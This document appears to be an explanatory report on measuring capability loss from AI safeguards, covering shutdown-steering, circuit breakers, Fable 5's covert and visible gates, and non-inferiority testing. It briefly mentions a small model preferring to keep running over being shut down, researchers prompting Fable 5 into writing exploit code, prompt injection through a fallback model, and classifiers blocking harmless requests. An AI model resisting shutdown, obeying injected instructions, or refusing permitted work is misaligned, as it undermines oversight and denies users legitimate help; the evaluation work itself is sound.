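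Sometimes an intervention does no damage because it hardly does anything. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) tried to make a very small model accept being shut down. A classifier checks whether a scenario is about shutdown. If it is and the model prefers to keep the process running, the system tries up to five steering strengths and keeps the weakest one that changes the choice to stopping. If none works, it leaves the model unsteered.

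The classifier wrongly flagged 8 of 96 harmless scenarios, and none of the model's final choices on them changed. This is weak evidence that steering is harmless, because steering rarely changed choices even when the classifier was right. In 84 cases, the classifier correctly flagged a shutdown scenario and the model preferred to keep running, but steering changed only 2 of those choices (2.4%). Davaripour presented every scenario with its two options in both orders, so the 8 false positives gave 16 chances for a change. At a rate of 2.4%, all 16 choices would stay the same about two times in three. A stronger intervention, which Davaripour recommends working towards, could easily do more harm on the same 8 scenarios.

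### Circuit breakers, which have no switch

Circuit breakers don't fit the four-run design because retraining builds the intervention into the model's weights. The original model provides the off run and the retrained model provides the gated run, but there is no switch to force the breaker on.

In 2024, Zou and colleagues checked whether circuit breakers reduced capability by using ordinary benchmarks such as MT-Bench. Damage was least likely to appear there because MT-Bench's everyday conversations resemble much of the retain set. The retain set also included over-refusal questions, so anyone who tests circuit breakers on a public over-refusal set should first check that the training data didn't include that set.

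Ordinary benchmarks missed damage caused by the unlearning method RMU, which also works by disrupting activations. A single alarming term in the prompt revealed the damage, which is a reason to test circuit breakers harder. They may do better than RMU, since their training included harmless questions that sound dangerous.

An evaluator who has both models can turn Zou and colleagues' comparison of activations into a count of firings:

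1. Have the original model answer every task.
2. Feed each task and that answer to both models, and record how similar their activations are at each token. Both models must read identical text, because different text would produce different activations even without a breaker.
3. Do the same with ordinary text that neither training set contained, and find the similarity that only 1 text in 1,000 falls below.
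4. Count a task as a firing if its similarity falls below that cut-off at any point.
5. Let the retrained model write its own answers, and compare the two models' scores on the tasks that fired and on the rest.

The loss on the tasks where the breaker fired is its conditional loss. The loss on the rest measures how far retraining has shifted the model in general. The evaluator should repeat the count with a stricter and a looser cut-off. If the conditional loss changes a lot, the breaker probably disrupts answers to varying degrees, and a firing rate describes it poorly.

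The closest approximation to a forced-on run puts a passage that reliably trips the breaker before an ordinary question. The original and retrained models must get the same passage, since it may distract the original model too. The original model's drop in score measures the distraction, and any further drop in the retrained model is due to the breaker. This test may understate the damage if the disruption fades once the passage ends.

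### Fable 5's invisible safeguard

Anthropic's first safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing models would have been very hard for outsiders to test, because it altered answers without any sign that it had done so. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the system card's original wording, which Anthropic later changed. The safeguard targeted work such as building the systems that train large models and designing the chips those models run on. It limited the model's effectiveness through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a model by training a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

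At that rate, a benchmark of 1,000 questions drawn from ordinary traffic would have had a 74% chance of containing no affected questions. Even if the safeguard had ruined every answer it acted on, the average score would have fallen by only 0.03 points. But if the affected organisations made up 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard acted on 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than average, which would make the share smaller.

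Most public benchmarks aren't drawn from traffic, and few contain work of this kind. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long engineering problems, comes closer than most because one problem is to design new methods for training models. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 ranked first on it but gave no score for Mythos 5, so readers had no run with the intervention off to compare it with. The system card's summary table has scores for both models on only four benchmarks, three on general software and command-line work and one on operating a computer through its screen.

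A low score would have proved little anyway, because a weakened answer would have looked like an ordinary mistake. Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about whether a determined rival could learn to spot the weakened answers. One argued that a few hours of studying the patterns would be enough. Another replied that this isn't obvious for someone who has never seen the model's full-strength work. A tester who has no run with the intervention off faces the same problem.

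Anthropic's figure of 0.03% described how often the gate would trigger the interventions. Anthropic separately expected the interventions themselves to have "minimal behavioral impact" apart from making the model less effective at developing frontier models. Testing that second claim would have meant forcing the interventions on while the model did unrelated programming and research, which only Anthropic could do.

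The early prototypes show why such a test is worth running. Anthropic compared their repeated reasoning failures to the "answer thrashing" it had seen in an earlier model. It was studying the prototypes out of concern for the model's welfare, so it tracked signs of distress in the model's visible behaviour and with internal probes. The version it launched caused no more apparent distress than having no safeguard. This is some evidence that the worst failures had gone, but a model can give wrong answers without showing distress.

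Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers objected within hours of the release. By 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic had apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for originally choosing an invisible safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one could be targeted more narrowly, which let the company launch quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic now says it made the wrong trade-off.

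Secrecy has some merit because some automated attacks stall when the system gives no clear signal. But it also deprives developers of the complaints they use to improve their gates. After the change, one commenter reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told.

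The visible safeguard is much easier to test, even if it has more false positives, because every firing leaves a record. Anyone can also do the forced-on run by giving the same tasks to Opus 4.8.

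## Deciding whether capability was preserved, and when to test again

Once an evaluator has counted the firings and measured the losses, someone has to decide whether the losses are small enough to say that the safeguard preserved the model's capabilities. A small test, or one that rarely triggers the gate, will usually find no statistically significant difference even when the loss is large. The common rule of concluding that the safeguard caused no loss when the difference isn't significant is therefore unreliable for such tests.

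### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no loss. With little data, almost no result is surprising, so the test usually doesn't reject the assumption of no loss, whether or not it is true.

For *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, Mercor ran Fable 5 on APEX-Agents, a set of 480 professional-services tasks, before and after Anthropic added a stricter cybersecurity classifier in July 2026. The pass rate was 43.6% before and 43.3% after, which Mercor called statistically flat.

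If each figure came from one independent attempt at every task, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 points, and the 90% interval for the loss would run from about −5.0 to 5.6 points. The result would then be consistent with no loss or with a loss of 5 points. The true interval is probably narrower, because Mercor seems to have made several attempts at each task. It counts 243 of the 480 tasks (51%) as solved, which fits a 43.3% pass rate only if one success in several attempts was enough. Even so, "flat" means that Mercor could not detect a change, and readers might easily take it to mean that the classifier had no effect.

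Logging when the new classifier fired could have settled the question with less effort. If it had fired on none of the 480 tasks, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.6 points on its effect on similar tasks.

### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the starting assumption. It assumes that the loss is unacceptable until the data rule that out. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment, perhaps a cheaper one, isn't much worse than the standard one. For a safeguard, it works like this:

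1. Before running anything, choose the largest acceptable loss, *δ*.
2. Measure the loss and its standard error.
3. Calculate the upper limit, which is the measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors.
4. Conclude that the safeguard preserved capability only if the upper limit is below *δ*.

If the true loss is *δ* or more, this procedure will wrongly declare success at most about 5% of the time. The upper limit is also the top of the 90% interval. If the whole interval lies above *δ*, the safeguard has failed. If *δ* falls inside the interval, the test is inconclusive and the evaluator needs more data.

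The September results for Terminal-Bench 4.0 show how the verdict depends on the limit *δ*. Mythos 5.1 beat Fable 5.1 by 5.1 points, with a standard error of about 2.5 points for the difference, so the 90% interval runs from about 1 to 9 points. Fable 5.1's safeguards would pass if *δ* were 10 points and fail if it were half a point, while a *δ* of 3 points would make the result inconclusive. The gap is probably real, but the loss could still be acceptable. An evaluator who sees the interval before choosing *δ* could pick a value that gives any of these verdicts.

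A sensible *δ* is well below the model's lead over its fallback. On Mercor's software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, Fable 5 originally led Opus 4.8 by about 20 points. With a *δ* of 25 points, Anthropic could have handed every task to Opus 4.8 and still passed.

If the benchmark never triggers the gate, a gated safeguard will pass the test whatever limit is set, so the evaluator has to run the test on flagged tasks.

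Sloppy work also makes a pass more likely. If a configuration error leaves the intervention off in both runs, the two scores will match. Evaluators have less reason to track down this error than they would in an ordinary significance test, because it produces the result they hoped for instead of hiding a difference they were looking for. A good precaution is to run the same tasks with a deliberately bad intervention, such as a fallback to a very small model, and check that it fails the test.

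### Four separate verdicts

One verdict for the whole system would let a good result in one place hide a bad one in another. An evaluator should set a limit for each of these and judge them separately:

1. the loss on the unflagged path
2. the false-positive rate
3. the conditional loss on harmless flagged tasks
4. the overall loss for the worst-affected group

A safeguard can pass any three of these and fail the fourth. Circuit breakers, for example, could fail only on the unflagged path.

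APEX-SWE shows why the last verdict can't come from an average. With the July classifier, Fable 5's score fell from 61.3% to 59.3% on the Integration half of the benchmark. On the Observability half, which involves diagnosing faults from the kind of data that running software produces, it fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The average loss of 10.7 points overstates the drop on Integration and understates it on Observability. Mercor concluded that the new version struggles more with diagnosis than with construction, but the classifier may simply have flagged more of the diagnosis tasks.

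A company doesn't need a statistical correction for running four tests if it requires all four verdicts to be favourable before claiming that capability was preserved. The claim is wrong only if at least one limit was really exceeded, and the test of that limit had at most a 5% chance of passing.

Requiring a safeguard to pass all four tests means that good safeguards will fail more often. If a safeguard truly meets all four limits and has an 80% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all four is only 0.8⁴, or 41%, assuming the tests are independent. Raising that to 80% requires about a 95% chance of passing each test, and therefore considerably more tasks in each.

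### An invented check from start to finish

Every number in this example is invented. A company adds a gate that sends flagged requests to a weaker model. Before testing it, the evaluators name the user groups they'll check and decide to accept a loss of up to 0.5 points on unflagged tasks, a false-positive rate of up to 0.5%, a conditional loss of up to 10 points, and an overall loss of up to 1 point for any of those groups.

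The evaluators start with a standard benchmark of 10,000 questions. The score is 81.3% both with and without the intervention. According to the shadow log, the gate fired on only 4 questions, or 0.04%, so the intervention couldn't have lowered the score by more than 0.04 percentage points through flagged answers. The evaluators therefore don't use the unchanged score to judge the intervention.

The benchmark is useful for judging the unflagged path. Of the 9,996 unflagged answers, 29 differ between the runs with the intervention on and off. Two runs with the intervention off differ on 31, so the 29 differences look like ordinary noise. Even if all 29 answers had gone from right to wrong, the loss would be 0.29 percentage points, with an upper limit of 0.40, so the unflagged path passes.

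Next, they run the gate in shadow mode on 100,000 real requests that reviewers have confirmed are harmless. It fires on 280 of them, so the false-positive rate is 0.28%, with an upper limit of 0.31%, which also passes.

To measure the conditional loss, they use a stress set of 900 harmless tasks that trigger the gate, in the same mix as flagged traffic. The system gets 252 of them right only with the intervention off and 54 right only with it on. The loss is (252 − 54) / 900, or 22 points. The two answers differ in correctness on 306 tasks, or 34%, so the standard error is

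√((0.34 − 0.22²) / 900) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

The 90% interval, 19 to 25 points, is entirely above the 10-point limit, so the intervention fails. Collecting more data is very unlikely to change that.

Multiplying the two results gives the overall loss, 0.0028 × 22, or about 0.06 points. But biology users, who sent only 2,000 of the 100,000 requests, received 240 of the 280 false positives, a rate of 12%. The rate for everyone else was 0.04%, the same as on the benchmark. The biology tasks in the stress set also lost about 22 points, so the overall loss for biology users is 0.12 × 22, or about 2.6 points.

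| Verdict | Limit | Measured | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the unflagged path | 0.5 points | At most 0.29 points | Up to 0.40 | Pass |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.28% | 0.25% to 0.31% | Pass |
| Conditional loss | 10 points | 22 points | 19 to 25 | Fail |
| Loss for biology users | 1 point | 2.6 points | About 2.2 to 3.1 | Fail |

The company could honestly print this:

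Version 3 of the gate fired on 0.28% of harmless requests in our October sample and lowered accuracy on those requests by about 22 points. The average loss over all harmless requests was about 0.06 points, but for biology users it was about 2.6 points, which is more than we consider acceptable.

It could not honestly print this:

> The safeguard preserves the model's capabilities, since accuracy on a 10,000-question benchmark was unchanged at 81.3%.

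The accuracy figure is correct, but the intervention acted on only 4 of the questions. A claim that the safeguard reduces performance by only 0.06 points would be easier to defend, because that is a fair estimate of the average, but it would still mislead a biologist who sends 50 requests a week. The gate would fire on about six of those requests, and the biologist would lose a little over one good answer.

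The separate verdicts also help the developers decide what to fix. They could reduce the loss for biology users to 1 point by using a fallback model that loses about 8 points on flagged tasks instead of 22. They could also get there by keeping the current fallback and reducing the false-positive rate for biology users from 12% to about 4.5%, but the conditional loss would still be far over its limit. The company might decide that the protection justifies the lost capability and release the gate as it is, but that is a judgement about safety, and the two failed verdicts would still be failures.

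### Fable 5's gate from June to September 2026

These verdicts apply to only one version of the gate. Anthropic changed Fable's gate several times between June and September 2026, and each change made some earlier results out of date.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's description of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch, with nearly all biology blocked and a wide margin for cybersecurity | Fires in under 5% of sessions on average |
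| July 1 | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | Blocks one bypass in over 99% of cases, with more false positives in coding |
| August 7 | New biology rules and a retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with a new base model and a revised cybersecurity gate | About 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives |

The July change followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended both models. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1 with a classifier trained to block the researchers' technique. It acknowledged that this classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more, so the June figure of under 5% of sessions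 was no longer a reliable guide for programmers.

The August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, but total fallbacks fell by about 67% on Claude.ai and only about 7% on the developer platform. *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the update as "cutting blocked questions by about 85%". A developer who read only that line would have expected a much larger drop in total fallbacks than the platform's 7%.

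The difference comes from the mix of traffic. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on both products and other fallbacks didn't change, biology must have caused about 79% of all fallbacks on Claude.ai (67 / 85) and about 8% on the developer platform (7 / 85).

The update would also have changed the conditional loss, even with the same base model and fallback. On Claude.ai, biology's share of fallbacks would have dropped from 79% to about 36%. Assume, for illustration, invented losses of 10 points on flagged biology requests and 30 on other flagged requests. The conditional loss would then have risen from about 14 points to 23, because the update removed mostly the less damaging firings. The overall loss would still have fallen by nearly half.

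Anthropic describes the September cut of about 60% in two ways: the new cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These reductions may differ because interventions include correct blocks. The number of interventions per session could also fall sharply while the share of sessions with at least one hardly changes.

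Part of the cut also comes from a change in policy, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 wasn't. Suppose 100 of the old gate's firings would count as false positives under the new policy, and 40 of those were requests to find vulnerabilities. If 40 false positives remain and none of them concerns finding vulnerabilities, users would see a 60% cut, but the detector's mistakes on other requests would have fallen by only a third, from 60 to 40.

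The 60% cut in interventions per session also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the new rate with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which might mean the stricter July gate. If that gate produced more than 2.5 times as many false positives as the June launch gate, a 60% cut would still leave users worse off than at launch. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 seems to rule this out. According to Anthropic, the new safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, even though it widened the safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks.

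It is unclear which gate was active when Anthropic benchmarked Fable 5.1. In a footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic attributes the 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 to tasks where "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". If Anthropic ran the benchmark before it finished the new gate, the gap reflects a gate that most Fable 5.1 users never encountered, and the loss for those users may be smaller. paddo treats the gap as the reduction in the released product's performance. Elsewhere on the launch page, Anthropic says that it tested Fable 5.1 with its production safeguards on, which supports paddo's reading.

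A new version of a model can also score higher because the scoring became more generous. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. But Fable 5 got zero whenever its safeguards intervened, while Fable 5.1 got credit for the fallback model's work. Some of the 14-point improvement may come from that difference, but Anthropic doesn't report the number of interventions, which would show how much.

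### When a new gate looks like a worse model

After Fable 5 returned in July, many users thought Anthropic had made the model itself worse. BridgeBench, an independent coding benchmark, reran its tests, and Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. The safeguards had diverted 9 of the 12 tasks, and BridgeBench scored each of those as zero.

The nine zeros explain nearly all of the drop. Three perfect marks out of 12 would average 25.0, so the published 25.9 can't be a plain average of marks out of 100. BridgeBench must weight the tasks unequally or use another formula. If the weights are close to equal, Fable 5 did very well on the three tasks it was allowed to finish, which is some evidence that the model had not become worse.

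paddo goes further and says that the weights were the same. That's likely, because Anthropic announced a new classifier and mentioned no change to the model. But three tasks can't rule out a moderate decline. BridgeBench's results give no good reason to think that the model changed, which is weaker than showing that it didn't. A proper test would take several hundred tasks that neither the June gate nor the July gate flags, compare the scores from before and after, and apply a non-inferiority limit to the difference.

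BridgeBench and Mercor tested the same gate change. BridgeBench measured a loss of 60 points on debugging, while Mercor measured losses of about 11 points on APEX-SWE and 0.3 on APEX-Agents. Some of the difference is due to scoring, since Mercor counted the fallback model's answers, and much of the rest is probably due to the choice of tasks. Someone who had seen only one of these results could have concluded that the July update caused a severe loss, a moderate one or almost none.

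### What should trigger a retest

Not every change requires repeating every test. The table lists what to repeat after each kind of change.

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New threshold | False-positive rate, conditional loss and worst-affected group |
| New classifier or policy | The same three, with new tasks added to the stress set |
| New base model | All four verdicts |
| New fallback model | Conditional loss and worst-affected group |
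| New traffic mix | False-positive rate and worst-affected group, plus new weights for the conditional loss |

A new threshold is the easiest change to retest. If the evaluator saved the gate's scores from shadow mode, they can recalculate the false-positive rate without running anything, and they only need to grade the tasks that one threshold flags and the other doesn't. If the hidden instructions or length limits on ordinary answers change, the evaluator needs to test the unflagged path again, even if the gate stays the same.

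A new base model can greatly change the conditional loss even if the gate and the fallback stay the same, because users lose more at each firing as the protected model improves relative to the fallback. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Anthropic reported 24.7% for Fable 5, 29.0% for Opus 5 and 52.6% for Fable 5.1. Handing a typical task to Opus 5 would not have lowered the score on average if Fable 5 was the protected model, but would lower it by about 24 points with Fable 5.1.

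Anthropic upgraded its biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 over the summer, while cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8 in September. An evaluator who measured the conditional loss for biology in June would therefore need to measure it again, even for requests that every version of the gate flags.

A new fallback model also needs a safety test. In one of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model read while coding. paddo reports that every successful attack came through an answer from the fallback model, and none through the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself. Replacing the fallback could therefore change both how well the system answers and how well it resists attacks.

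Changes in traffic are easy to miss because they don't come with a release. A company might sign up a large hospital, or students might return after the summer. The gate would treat each request as before, but the average false-positive rate would change, and the worst-affected group might be one that sent few requests when the evaluators chose their groups.

Outside evaluators have a harder time knowing when to test again, because a company can change its intervention without telling them. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and can change independently of the model. Evaluators can rerun a small, fixed set of harmless tasks every week or so, counting only how often the intervention triggers. A clear change in the count is a reason to repeat the full tests.

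The tester's 120 questions would have worked well for detecting the August update. In June, the gate blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of the 15 virology questions. Anthropic has since said the update makes the gate fire 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. At that rate, only about 2 of the 15 high-school questions would still trigger it. Most of the virology questions probably still would, because virology remains restricted.

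The same questions would probably have missed the July update. The gate blocked none of the 15 computer-security questions in June, and the new classifier's extra false positives came in coding and debugging, which multiple-choice questions don't involve. A set meant to catch changes in Fable's gate would also need some debugging tasks, preferably ones that trigger the gate only some of the time, because even a small change in the threshold is likely to change how often they trigger it.
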